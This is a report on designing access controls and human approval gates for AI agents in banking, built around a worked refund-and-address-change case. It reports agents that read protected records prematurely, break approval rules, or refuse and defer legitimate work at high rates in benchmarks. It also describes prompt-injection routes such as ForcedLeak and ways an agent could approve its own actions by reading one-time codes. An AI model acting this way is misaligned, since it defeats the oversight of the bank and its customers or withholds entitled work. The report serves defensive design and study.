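4. If the real Ana signs in, the bank's software attaches her customer number to the session. The address tool accepts a new address but no customer number, so the model cannot select anyone else's record.

In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of phone agents on a utility's billing line, the account tools block access until the caller is verified. They then use only the verified account, even if the model supplies a different identifier. A failed attempt doesn't reveal which detail was wrong, and three failures block further attempts.

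The details callers must supply are a weaker point. The billing line asks for an account number, a full name and one more item, such as a postcode. A sample policy in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) rejects a name alone but accepts any two of date of birth, email, phone number and address. A former partner of Ana's would know all four. A code sent to her email does not help if the impostor has broken into her mailbox.

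EU law generally requires customers to use two independent elements to access payment accounts online. The two must come from different categories: something only the customer knows, something she has and something she is. A passkey on Ana's phone, unlocked with her fingerprint, combines the last two. The bank can also hold the change for approval and alert Ana through her existing contact details, in case someone has stolen the phone as well.

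Authentication also prevents accidental mix-ups between customers. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 retail tasks. The lookup tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. They also prove that this is partly a limit of the tool. If every permitted lookup gives the same result whether one record matches or two, no agent can act more cautiously when there are two until it asks a question.

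Showing the agent both customers reduced the errors, but agents then revealed the other customer's data in almost a third of conversations. A better lookup asked for the customer's street and returned a record only if the street matched. With this lookup, agents never touched the wrong account and completed 66.5% of tasks, about as many as when there was only one such customer. Zhao and colleagues caution that the lookup would return a record to anyone who knows the street, so a firm still needs authentication.

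### The confused deputy

The trainee who gets an agent to create a refund is exploiting a confused deputy, a program led to use its wide permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, trace the term to a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write to a directory that also held the billing records. A user with no access to those records named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

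With prompt injection, an attacker only has to leave text where the agent will read it, whereas Hardy's user had to run the compiler. A CRM contains a lot of text that customers wrote in complaints, emails and web forms. Suppose the impostor puts an instruction into a complaint form, and two days later Jonas asks the agent to summarise his open cases. The agent reads the complaint with Jonas's permissions, and if the injection works, it carries out the impostor's request using access the impostor never had.

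A valid token doesn't prevent this, but the three-way rule limits the damage. A summary requires reading Jonas's open cases, so the purpose excludes other customers' records and any message to an outside address.

ForcedLeak was a flaw of this kind in Agentforce. The security firm Noma disclosed it in September 2025 and rated its severity at 9.4 out of 10. Noma showed that text submitted through a public sales enquiry form could later lead an agent to send CRM data, such as potential customers' contact details, outside the firm. This was possible because the agent was allowed to read more of the CRM than the enquiry required and to send output to any web address on a trusted list. The registration of one domain on that list had lapsed, so anyone could have bought it.

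Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output, which blocked the route by which data could leave. Models could still mistake data for instructions, and each firm still had to limit what its own agents could read.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Overly broad access is also dangerous when nobody deceives the agent. Many firms had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites, to their Salesforce records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from these connections to copy large amounts of data. Google found that the theft lasted from about 8 to 18 August and did not involve a flaw in the Salesforce platform (Krebs on Security, 2025). A Google analyst said over 700 organisations were potentially affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft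 Drift Integration*.

The stolen tokens were valid, so Salesforce treated the attackers as Drift. According to CyberInsider, they exported records of users, accounts, support cases and sales opportunities. They then searched this data for passwords and cloud access keys. The attackers were using the permission each firm had given Drift when it connected the chatbot. A sales chatbot seems unlikely to need to export support cases in bulk, and a narrower permission would have let the attackers take less data.

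Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's app marketplace, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Field Effect adds that Salesforce disabled all its integrations with Salesloft. These steps could not recover the copied data, so Wiz advised firms to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift. The search for passwords also shows a limit of field permissions, because a seemingly harmless field such as a case description can contain anything somebody has pasted into it.

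### Whether agents hold data back on their own

In *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), Salesforce researchers tested whether nine models would protect confidential data in a realistic but synthetic CRM. They asked the models for other customers' personal data, internal figures and confidential company knowledge, all of which the models should have refused to share. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time.

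Adding an explicit confidentiality rule to the instructions helped, but it often lowered performance on legitimate tasks. For single questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, while its score on two legitimate customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini, a small model, had the highest refusal rate, at 62.9%. The rule usually had less effect in longer conversations.

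These models are now far out of date. Zhao and Lin's DeputyBench, from November 2026, tests newer ones with pairs of situations that share the same request. In one pair, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. In one version the recipient has passed verification, and the agent should open the confidential bank details and pay. In the other the verification has failed, and the agent should refuse without opening them. Three of the 11 results on its 100 pairs were:

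| Model | Both versions handled correctly | Opened protected data without permission, but did no other harm | Refused or deferred legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 39.5% |

Gemini 4 Neon never carried out a forbidden payment, export or change, but it read protected records too early, often fetching them at the same time as the policy. Across all models, 78% of violations were premature reads, so a test that checked only final actions would have missed most of them. Only 9% were wrong decisions made after the agent had seen the deciding facts. The exact percentages are of little use to a bank, because Zhao and Lin used trial runs to choose difficult tasks, and 42 of the 100 tasks restrict what the agent may read.

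In a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted records, success ranged from 31% to 86% across four models. It rose to at least 97% for all four when the request included a short list of conditions to check. This is encouraging, but the set is small and somebody has to know the right conditions for each task. Zhao and Lin conclude that business systems must still enforce access themselves. An agent can delay a refund while it checks the rules, but if the model has already read someone's salary, refusing the request afterward can't undo that.

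*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate attacks on agents in a simulated Salesforce system, among many other environments. Attacks that came through material the agent read or used, rather than from the user, succeeded about 4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and about 70% against Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent framework. The two agents scored similarly on ordinary CRM tasks, at 83% and 86%, so Claude's greater resistance did not depend on being less useful. Chen and colleagues had refined the attacks against an agent based on GPT-5.1, which may have made them less effective against some other models.

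### Fields that become sensitive together

Permissions usually cover one field at a time, but harmless fields can reveal sensitive information when combined. Security specialists call this the aggregation problem. For example, a firm's records may show that Ana has a new address and that she shares an account with Ben. Together, these facts may reveal that the couple has separated. If Ben then asks a customer-facing agent where the account's letters go, a correct answer could tell him where Ana now lives. His right to see the joint account doesn't automatically include her home address.

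Calculated results can undo a restriction in the same way. Suppose an earlier mortgage case contains a summary with a household income of €90,000, and Ana's record shows that she earns €38,000. Anyone who can read both can work out that Ben earns €52,000, even though his salary field is closed. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) describes how limits on the original data have no effect once a system stores a legitimately calculated result and later serves it to someone with fewer rights. The bank would need to give the summary the same restrictions as the most sensitive field used to calculate it.

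Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. Parkinson and colleagues point to agents that have private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to communicate with the outside. Each is normal by itself, but together they allow the kind of leak that ForcedLeak made possible. In their proposed system, extra access becomes more expensive for the agent as it approaches a forbidden combination. The multiplier is

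*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*),

where *φ* is the share of the combination that the agent has already held in the session. With one of the three elements, extra access costs 1.5 times as much, and with two it costs three times as much. The system refuses the third. Giving back a permission doesn't lower *φ*, because the model may still have the data in its input. The proposal is a design, and Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well it works.

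Ana's case needs all three elements because the agent reads her message, looks at her account and replies. A strict ban on combining them would leave her without an answer. The bank could let the agent draft the reply and have a separate program deliver it only to Ana's authenticated inbox in the banking app. The agent could not then choose the recipient, so a planted instruction could not redirect the reply.

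### Limits that are too tight

Every restriction can also block information the agent needs. If it can't read earlier cases, it may not notice that the shop has already returned Ana's €180, and the bank could pay her a second time. If it can't see fraud warnings, it may treat her address change and limit increase as routine. The bank can keep the warnings hidden and run a separate check that returns only an instruction to pass the case to Jonas.

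Tight limits also create work for people. An agent that lacks access has to ask for it, and staff who want to finish a case tend to grant it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Staff may also copy the missing data into the chat, which bypasses the field limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks that a restriction prevents.

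The bank could start with narrow limits and review the agent's refused requests every week. If the agent is repeatedly refused access to merchants' notes in refund cases, and staff keep finding that those cases required them, the bank can let the agent read that field in refund cases. The agent's access in address changes and credit decisions would stay the same.

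## What counts as a human approval

Even with narrow permissions and a valid token, an agent can propose a refund that the bank should not pay. Bank policy therefore holds Ana's €180 at an approval gate. An approval is a decision by an authorised person, made before an action takes effect, to allow that exact action. Several other steps in a case can look like one:

| Step | Example | Why it isn't an approval |
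|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmation | Ana writes "yes, please refund me" | Ana can't authorise a payment by the bank |
| General instruction | Jonas tells the agent in the morning to refund any duplicate charges it finds | Nobody has looked at this refund |
| Notification | Jonas gets an email that the agent is refunding €180 | The refund goes ahead whether or not he reads it |
| Review after the fact | Jonas checks a sample of the week's refunds on Friday | The money has already left |

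All four have their uses. For the change of address, Ana's confirmation may be all that the policy requires.

A general instruction is easy to mistake for an approval because someone with authority gave it. The Agent Payments Protocol, a Google design for purchases by agents, separates the two. South explains that a user's broad instruction becomes a signed Intent Mandate, and approval of a particular purchase becomes a signed Cart Mandate. But if a purchase precisely meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate on the user's behalf. The signed record then shows that the purchase fits the instruction, though nobody may have looked at the purchase itself.

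### Conditions for a valid approval

The approver must have the authority to approve the action. If a trainee who can't create refunds clicks "approve" on Ana's refund, the bank still has no approval. The bank has to check who clicked and what that person may approve at that moment.

The approval must also cover the exact action, including its parameters. If Jonas approves "refund for Ana" and the agent then sends the €180 to an account number from a planted email, he has not approved that payment.

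The approver needs enough information to judge the action. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a prototype that controls which company data and actions an agent can reach. In one test, the prototype held the agent's email for approval, but the approval request did not include the message text. Someone who saw only that request couldn't tell an email with confidential prices from a harmless one. For Ana's refund, Jonas needs to see both charges, the destination account and any money the shop has already returned. As with policy checks, these facts should come from the bank's own systems, not from the agent.

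An approver must be able to refuse a request, and the refusal must hold. Jonas can't refuse if his screen offers only "approve" and "remind me later", and his refusal doesn't hold if the agent can resubmit the request until a more lenient colleague accepts it. In Pan and Hou's design, the agent receives the approver's reasons with the refusal. The bank should also block an identical request unless the facts have changed.

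Finally, an approval has to expire. If Jonas approves the refund on Monday and a fault delays the payment until Friday, the shop may have returned the €180 by then.

### From suspension to payment

For Ana's refund, a process that meets these conditions could work like this:

1. The agent outputs the tool call "create refund, €180". The policy decision point finds that the amount is above €100, and the enforcement point suspends the call.
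2. An approval service, which runs separately from the agent, saves the amount, currency, account number and case, and the identities of the agent and the person it acts for.
3. The service sends Jonas a request that shows these parameters and the bank's record of both charges.
4. The agent receives a reply that the refund is pending and continues with the change of address.
5. Jonas authenticates himself and approves. The service binds his decision to the saved parameters.
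6. Just before payment, the service checks that the approval is still valid, that Jonas still has the authority to give it, and that the bank's rules still permit the refund.
7. The payment system receives a transaction token for €180, makes the refund and marks the approval as used.
8. The agent receives the result and can draft a message to Ana.

To bind the decision in step 5, the service can hash the parameters, producing a short digital fingerprint that changes if any of them changes. It then signs the hash together with Jonas's identity and the expiry time. Before payment, it recomputes the hash from the call it is about to release and stops the payment if the two hashes differ.

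The check in step 6 matters because an approval satisfies only the rule that sent the refund to review. The approval doesn't override a rule that denies the refund, such as a ban on paying into frozen accounts.

Pan and Hou built an approval stage of this kind into work-order management software, where 20 of 85 tools require approval. Their system saves the tool's name, its parameters, the records it has identified and the risk assessment. After approval, it resumes from this saved copy instead of having the model produce the call again. This prevents what they call "parameter drift", in which the model could output a different amount or account the second time.

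The approval stage, as described, has no expiry time and no fresh check before the action resumes. An action approved the next morning would still use the saved parameters, even though the account might have changed overnight. A bank that copied the design would have to add both safeguards.

The action must also run only once. Suppose the payment system makes the refund but its reply gets lost, so the agent's program tries again. Pan and Hou handle this with an idempotency key, an identifier computed from some of the call's parameters. If the same key arrives again within a set period (24 hours by default), the system returns the first result without running the action again.

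If a bank's key were based only on account and amount, the system would treat a second, unrelated refund of €180 to Ana that afternoon as a repeat and not pay it. A retry after 24 hours would go through and pay her twice. The bank could avoid both problems by using the approval's unique number as the key and keeping a permanent list of used numbers.

### When something changes during the wait

Suppose the shop reports that it has already returned €20, so Ana is owed only €160. The approval for €180 no longer matches the refund, and the agent has to submit a new request even though the amount is lower. This takes Jonas a little time, but otherwise software would have to determine which changes are harmless. If Jonas expects the amount to change, he could approve "up to €180", as long as the request he sees and approves includes that limit.

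If Jonas doesn't answer, the request should expire without a refund. His silence can't count as approval, because he may just be in a meeting. The service can pass the request to an authorised colleague before it expires, and the agent can tell Ana that the bank is still checking her complaint.

Now suppose Jonas approves the refund at 13:50. At 14:00 the fraud team freezes the account because the new address and the request for a higher limit arrived together. Kasselman and colleagues require systems that receive notice of a revocation or a raised risk to stop using earlier authorisation decisions that are no longer valid. The refund therefore has to stop, even though Jonas's approval hasn't expired and the refund still matches its parameters. If the fraud team lifts the freeze, Jonas should decide again, because he didn't know about the suspicion the first time.

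### A click in the agent's own window

An "approve" button is easiest to put in the window where Jonas already works with the agent. Kasselman and colleagues write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Under their draft, the click must lead the authorisation server to issue a matching grant that other systems can verify.

The agent's program both displays the button and reports the click, so the payment system can't distinguish a report of a real click from one caused by a bug or an attacker. A grant from the authorisation server doesn't rely on that report, because the server authenticates Jonas and obtains his decision itself. The button can stay as a convenient way to start that process.

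### Approval on a separate device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an existing standard for obtaining such a grant. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, designed it for cases in which a person approves on a different device from the one that needs the access. One of their examples is a shopper who uses a phone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal. For the refund, CIBA would work like this:

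1. The agent's program authenticates itself to the authorisation server and sends a request that identifies Jonas.
2. The server returns a request identifier and an expiry time.
3. The server sends a prompt to Jonas's phone, where he authenticates himself and approves or refuses.
4. If he approves, the program exchanges the identifier for an access token. The identifier then stops working.

In another version of step 4, the server sends the token directly to the program. The standard also has an optional user code, a secret that Jonas must supply before the server sends the prompt. The code prevents someone who knows only his username from flooding his phone with requests.

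South considers CIBA particularly well suited to agents because the agent can keep working while it waits, and a "binding message" can give the approver rich context about the action. The claim about context seems optimistic. In the standard, the message is optional, should be fairly short, and is meant to let the user check that the prompts on both devices belong to the same transaction. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* limits it to eight characters and doesn't allow a euro sign. Jonas might see "RF-7C21", which doesn't identify Ana, the amount or the account. He would also have at most five minutes to respond.

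Other versions of CIBA allow more detail. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity scheme, requires a readable statement of purpose in its requests for identity data. IBM accepts structured authorisation details, which could include the amount and the account. The bank would still have to make sure Jonas's phone displays them. The bank could also adopt the stricter CIBA profile in the OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API*, which covers access to financial data and other higher-risk uses.

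Kasselman and colleagues also suggest CIBA, but note that it doesn't fit well when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task. CIBA begins when the client, here the agent's program, requests authorisation. In Ana's case, the need for approval arises only when the enforcement point stops a call. A bank can use CIBA to obtain Jonas's answer, but it has to build its own procedure for saving the stopped call, linking his decision to it and resuming it afterward, because CIBA doesn't provide one.

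*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes another approach, in which the authorisation server collects the user's approval directly. When the agent's program requests a token for a sensitive action, the server can reply that it needs a decision from the user and include a link to its own page, where the user reviews the action. The program checks back until there is an answer. The server signs a record of what the page displayed, how the user confirmed and when. Firms can set a maximum age for this record and require fresh consent after that.

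This would give Jonas more information than an eight-character message, and the bank could later prove what he saw. But the agent's program opens the page in the user's browser, so an agent that can operate the browser might press the button itself.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the principle that no one should be able to complete a sensitive transaction alone. For example, one bank employee enters a large payment and another releases it, so a theft requires two dishonest people, and a typing error goes through only if both miss it.

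Agents complicate this because they act on someone's authority. If Jonas tells the agent to refund a friend and then approves the refund, the record shows two actors, but Jonas made both decisions. Whether he may approve Ana's refund depends on the purpose of the €100 rule. If the bank only wants to catch the agent's mistakes, Jonas is a reasonable choice because he knows the case and didn't propose the refund. If it also wants to stop dishonest staff, a colleague has to approve the refund. A second agent wouldn't help, since it can't take responsibility for the payment.

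The bank can enforce the stricter version if the agent uses delegation. The token identifies Jonas as the person the agent is acting for, so the policy decision point can reject him as the approver.

CIBA issues a token for the person who approves. If Jonas's manager approves a refund on her phone, the agent could receive a token that carries her authority, even though she only meant to approve the refund under Jonas's authority. The bank should store her approval separately and keep Jonas as the subject of the refund's token.

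### An approval channel outside the agent's reach

A second approver does little good if the agent can supply the approval itself. Suppose the bank emails Jonas a one-time code for each refund, and the agent can read his mailbox because customers write to him there. The agent could enter the code before Jonas saw the message.

Mouzouni proposes a design rule to prevent this. For the riskiest actions an agent may request, such as signing a contract:

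- the approval channel must be outside the environment in which the agent runs;
- the agent must be unable to read from the channel or write to it;
- the approver must use a separate authentication factor, such as an app on a personal phone.

Less risky actions, such as sending an internal message, need only a confirmation in the agent's own interface. The agent can't request some actions at all, such as dismissing an employee.

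Mouzouni's prototype passed all eight tests of this rule. The one-time code never appeared in any response the agent could access, and the gate rejected 100 wrong codes, expired codes and attempts to replay an approval. The approval channel was simulated, so the tests show that the gate's logic worked, but not how secure a real phone or mailbox would be.

Mouzouni also compared the rule with the public documentation of four commercial platforms. All four could involve a person, but none met all three conditions:

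| Platform | How a person can be involved | Main problem under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Request for information by Outlook email | The answer returns as data that later steps of the agent can read |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Escalation to a person | This happens in the same conversation channel |
| AWS Bedrock | User confirmation through the agent's interface for programs | The confirmation returns in the same session |
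| Google Vertex AI | Confirmation before a tool call | The confirmed call becomes part of the model's next input |

None of the four required a separate authentication factor for approval. AWS came closest in another respect, because AgentCore runs its policy checks outside the agent's code, but those checks don't send a call to an approver.

The survey appears to describe the platforms as they were in early 2026. Vendors may have changed their products since then, so a bank should check their current documentation and test its own configuration. Mouzouni revised the paper in November and listed the corrections, none of which concerns the survey. Mouzouni, who works for an AI company, did the survey alone and says it would be stronger if people who have deployed the platforms replicated it.

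The rule also treats reading and writing as equally serious, which seems too strict. An agent that can write to the channel can approve its own refund, but one that can only read Jonas's answer after he has given it usually gains much less. Pan and Hou even return the approver's reasons to the agent deliberately. Reading becomes dangerous when the channel carries something the agent can use itself, such as a one-time code. On this view, Copilot Studio's result is less worrying than it looks in the table, provided the agent can't alter or forge the email reply.

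### The cost of a separate channel

One objection to separate channels is that they slow work down and make staff look for ways around them. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, triggering hundreds of calls within seconds. Nobody could consider each call, and South expects users who face so many prompts to approve them by reflex.

If Jonas had to unlock a phone for each approval, he would have another reason to want a blanket approval, such as one covering every refund the agent proposes that day. That could leave the bank worse off than it would be with a simple button in the agent's window, because its records would show strong authentication for refunds that nobody had looked at.

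The objection is convincing for frequent, low-risk actions but much weaker for infrequent ones where a mistake would be serious. For the frequent actions, South proposes using policy rules to approve or refuse them automatically, and sending a CIBA request only when an action looks unusual. The agent can also continue with other work while it waits, as in Pan and Hou's design, so a slow approval of the refund needn't delay Ana's change of address. Neither Mouzouni nor Pan and Hou report how long approvers took to respond, so the actual delay is hard to estimate.

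The bank can also make approvals quicker while keeping each one specific. Jonas could open a list of ten refunds, remove two that look doubtful and authenticate once for the other eight. The service would bind his decision to the parameters of each refund separately. Liu and colleagues suggest skipping the sign-in when the user already has a valid session and requesting only consent to the specific action. This is quicker still, but it drops the separate authentication factor that Mouzouni requires.

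If Jonas still wants a blanket approval, the €100 threshold may be too low. The person responsible for the refund policy can raise it after testing the change on stored cases. A blanket approval from Jonas would have much the same effect for a day, but without that test, and Jonas is authorized only to approve refunds, not to change the policy.

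## Which actions must wait for a person

The €100 threshold sends Ana's refund to Jonas, but it has no bearing on her new address or her card limit. The bank also has to decide which of the agent's other actions should wait for approval. The usual argument for approval gates goes like this:

1. A firm can't undo some errors.
2. Some decisions legally need a person.
3. A firm can't trust the model to judge which cases these are.
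4. The firm must therefore decide in advance which actions wait for a person, and enforce that decision outside the model.

### How well the premises hold

Some errors clearly can't be undone, such as emailing Ana's transactions to a stranger. But many errors become permanent only after a while. The bank can usually reverse a wrong refund while the €180 is still in Ana's account, but once she has spent it, the bank has to ask for it back. A wrong address does no harm until somebody posts a letter or a card to it. For errors like these, the premise supports a delay as much as a human decision. The bank could hold the new address for two days and alert Ana through her old contact details, so that she has time to object.

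EU law supports the legal premise only in part, since a bank can lawfully automate some credit decisions and offer a human review afterward.

Utah is considering a stricter rule for medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law of 24 November. Under the draft, an AI system could take clinical actions before a clinician reviews them only under a temporary agreement with the state. A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterward, or letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it doesn't count. Nor does a review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

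The premise about trust is the most open to dispute. Each firm chooses when an agent should take care and when it should ask a person, and a model can't work out that choice from the facts of a case. This is true even though a model that can handle a complaint can presumably tell a routine refund from a suspicious one, and Gemma almost always agreed with the human annotators in the VeriWeave tests.

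### Governed Agentic Process Automation

Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested what happens when a model has to decide by itself which cases must wait for a person. Their example is staff onboarding at a contact-centre company, where each new employee needs accounts and access rights. For each employee, the model chooses one of three levels of control: standard, enhanced or human approval.

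In the governed version, the model's choice is only a proposal. A separate program computes an escalation floor, and the system carries out whichever is stricter:

*g*(*e*) = max(*π*(*e*), *f*(*e*)),

where *e* is the case, *π*(*e*) is the level that the model proposes and *f*(*e*) is the floor. If the model's output is invalid, for example because it gives no reason, the system uses a fixed fallback that is never below the floor. The result therefore can't fall below the floor, whatever the model proposes.

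The program computes the floor from fields in the employee's record. High data access requires human approval if the employee is also a manager, an executive or a contractor. Other employees with high access, and other contractors, get at least the enhanced level. Everyone else gets at least the standard level. When several rules apply, the strictest one sets the floor.

Ana's bank could use the levels "proceed", "proceed and notify" and "wait for approval". Her €180 refund would have the floor "wait for approval", so it would wait even if the model proposed "proceed". An €80 refund would have the floor "proceed", but it would also wait if the model proposed "wait for approval", for example because the message resembled a known scam.

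The experiment used 166 synthetic employee profiles, which the company had built and judged realistic. Policy required human approval for 43 of them, all team leaders or supervisors. Pacella and colleagues ran two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with and without the floor:

| Configuration | Mandatory cases sent to a person | Other cases sent needlessly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 of 43 | 0 of 123 | 74.1% |
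| Qwen2.5 with floor | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 of 43 | 10 of 123 | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 with floor | 43 of 43 | 8 of 123 | 95.2% |

Qwen2.5 proposed "enhanced" for all 43 mandatory cases, which recognized the higher risk but was one level too low. Its accuracy of 74.1% does not reflect this error, because a program that never asked anyone would have scored the same. Qwen2.5 also gave the same level in all three runs for only 73% of profiles.

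Llama 3.1 sent too many cases to a person, and the floor can't correct that because it can only raise a level. The drop from ten needless cases to eight must therefore come from variation between runs. Even with the floor, about one in six requests that reached an approver didn't need to.

The perfect results with the floor are expected because the floor and the answer key come from the same policy. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge this and emphasize how the models behaved without the floor. But Qwen2.5 hadn't been given the policy, so the experiment shows that it couldn't guess what this company's policy required, not that it disobeys policy. The agents in the drug database test by Palumbo and colleagues did have the approval rule in their instructions and still broke it.

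The study covers one process and two models from 2024, both small enough to run on a single computer. Newer models might well guess better. The inputs were structured fields, so the study did not test prompt injection in free text. The guarantee also fails if a field is wrong, for instance if someone has recorded a contractor as an employee. Pacella and colleagues expect the method to suit identity checks and fraud screening at banks, but they haven't tested it there.

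A simpler objection is that the model adds nothing, because the fixed rule alone would have classified all 166 profiles correctly. Pacella and colleagues concede this for the onboarding decision. A model is useful above the floor, where it can flag cases that deserve a person's attention for reasons no rule anticipated. They also recommend showing the approver when the floor overruled the model. Otherwise Jonas might read the model's confident explanation of why the refund is routine without learning that policy required his approval.

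### Criteria for a gate

Someone at the bank still has to write the minimum list of actions that need a person's approval. Two criteria follow from the argument for requiring approval. One is whether the action has a legal or similarly significant effect on the customer, as a decision on credit, insurance cover or treatment does. This includes refusals, which are easy to overlook because they change nothing in the account. The other is whether the action can be reversed, which depends on someone noticing the error in time. If the bank can recall a payment for 24 hours but checks payments only on Fridays, most payment errors are permanent in practice.

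The amount of money at risk matters because it limits how much one error can cost. The bank should use this amount even when it doesn't appear in the tool call. A change of address, for example, contains no amount but can lead the bank to send a new card to a thief. The bank should also add up related actions, so that two refunds of €90 count as €180.

Disclosure outside the firm needs its own criterion because it cannot be undone and often involves no money. The risk depends on the content and the recipient. A message about Ana's own card can go to her authenticated banking inbox without approval, but sending it to an email address she gave an hour ago requires approval, as does any message that mentions Ben's purchases.

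An error can also do more harm to some customers than to others. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority describes vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. A week without €180 might annoy Ana, but it could leave someone else unable to pay the rent. The reason for a customer's vulnerability may be private health information, so the agent shouldn't read it. A separate check can read the record and return only a stricter floor to the agent.

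The last criterion is novelty. An error rate measured on a thousand duplicate charges is weak evidence about a case unlike any of them. Novelty is hard to write as a rule, although VeriWeave partly handles it by sending any action that no rule covers to review. Utah combines several routes to human review in a pilot where an AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The system must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can always request a human review (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The first route relies partly on the AI system's own judgement, which the bank has reason to distrust. A customer's request doesn't depend on that judgement, so the bank should, at a minimum, send a case to a person whenever the customer asks.

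If several criteria apply, the strictest should take precedence, as in the onboarding study. Averaging them would let a small amount of money offset a serious disclosure. Xu lists additional verification and evidence gathering as alternatives to human confirmation, so a high-risk action doesn't always have to go straight to a person. For a routine change of address, asking Ana to confirm in the banking app may protect her better than approval from Jonas, who doesn't know where she lives.

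### When a review is worth its cost

Where neither law nor policy requires a person, the bank can compare the cost of a review with the losses it prevents. A review pays for itself if

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*,

where *p* is the agent's error rate, *L* is the loss from an error, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and *k* is the cost of one review. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 2% of cases, reviewers catch 70% of mistakes, and a review takes €4 of staff time. A wrong refund costs the bank €180. A wrong limit increase could cost it €3,000, the difference between Ana's old limit and her new one. The expected savings per review are:

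- refund: 0.02 × €180 × 0.70 = €2.52
- limit increase: 0.02 × €3,000 × 0.70 = €42

Reviewing the refund costs more than it saves, but reviewing the limit increase saves about ten times its cost and would still pay for itself if reviewers caught only one error in 15. With these figures, a review pays for itself when an error would cost more than about €286.

The result for the refund depends heavily on the error rate. If the rate were 4% instead of 2%, the review would save €5.04 and be worth doing. The rule leaves out the cost of delay and the good refunds that reviewers refuse, both of which count against a review. If the bank can recover part of a wrong refund, *L* is lower.

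The refund should still wait for Jonas, even though the bank's €100 threshold looks too strict on these numbers, since a review at €100 pays for itself only if the agent is wrong at least 5.7% of the time. The formula counts only the bank's own losses, so it leaves out harm to Ana, and it can't justify denying her a human review that the law gives her. It also treats the error rate as fixed, but a thief who learned that nobody reviews refunds below €286 would request €280 repeatedly, and the error rate for those refunds would rise. The threshold may also exist to stop dishonest staff, whose thefts don't appear in the agent's error rate.

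The bank can therefore use the formula to require approvals beyond the policy's minimum, or as evidence for changing the policy. The agent shouldn't use it during a case to skip an approval that the policy requires.

### Gates along Ana's case

With these criteria, the bank could place its gates as follows:

| Step | Wait for a person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | No | Ana's sign-in establishes who she is, and the case stops if it fails |
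| Read the account | No | Permissions limit what the agent can see |
| Draft a reply | No | The text stays inside the bank |
| Send the reply | Only if it promises something or goes outside Ana's authenticated inbox | The bank can't take back a promise or a disclosure |
| Refund €180 | Yes | The amount is above €100 |
| Change the address | Yes, in this case | Ana's confirmation would normally be enough, but the request for a higher limit could mean fraud |
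| Prepare the limit increase | No | The recommendation has no effect until somebody uses it |
| Raise the limit or refuse | Yes | The decision has a significant effect on Ana, and an increase puts another €3,000 at risk |

Requiring approval only for the limit increase, the most serious action, isn't enough, because the check on the increase can depend on the customer's address. Suppose an impostor sent the message from Ana's mailbox. The agent changes the address before Jonas sees the request for a higher limit. Even if Jonas has the bank post a letter asking Ana to confirm the increase, the letter goes to the impostor, who confirms it.

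A late approval gate also works badly if the agent opened the wrong customer's record at the start. The transactions, income and recommendation would all be consistent because they would all relate to the same wrong person, so Jonas could study the summary carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

But a gate can also come too early. If Jonas had to approve the refund before the agent had read the account or asked the shop, he would have little to judge it by. A good place for the gate is after the agent has finished reading and drafting, but before the first action that is hard to undo or that a later check relies on. In Ana's case, that is before the address change. Jonas can then review all three requests together, which makes the possible fraud easier to see, and decide on each separately.

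### Approve everything, sort by risk, or act first

Some firms may prefer the simpler policy of having a person approve every write action. This is the default for workspace agents, which teams build in ChatGPT to carry out shared tasks through connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), the person who builds an agent can change its approval settings. Administrators control which apps and actions are available, and can set workspace-wide limits on the parameters that actions accept. OpenAI advises firms to decide how they will handle review, approval, rollback and incidents before deploying such agents widely.

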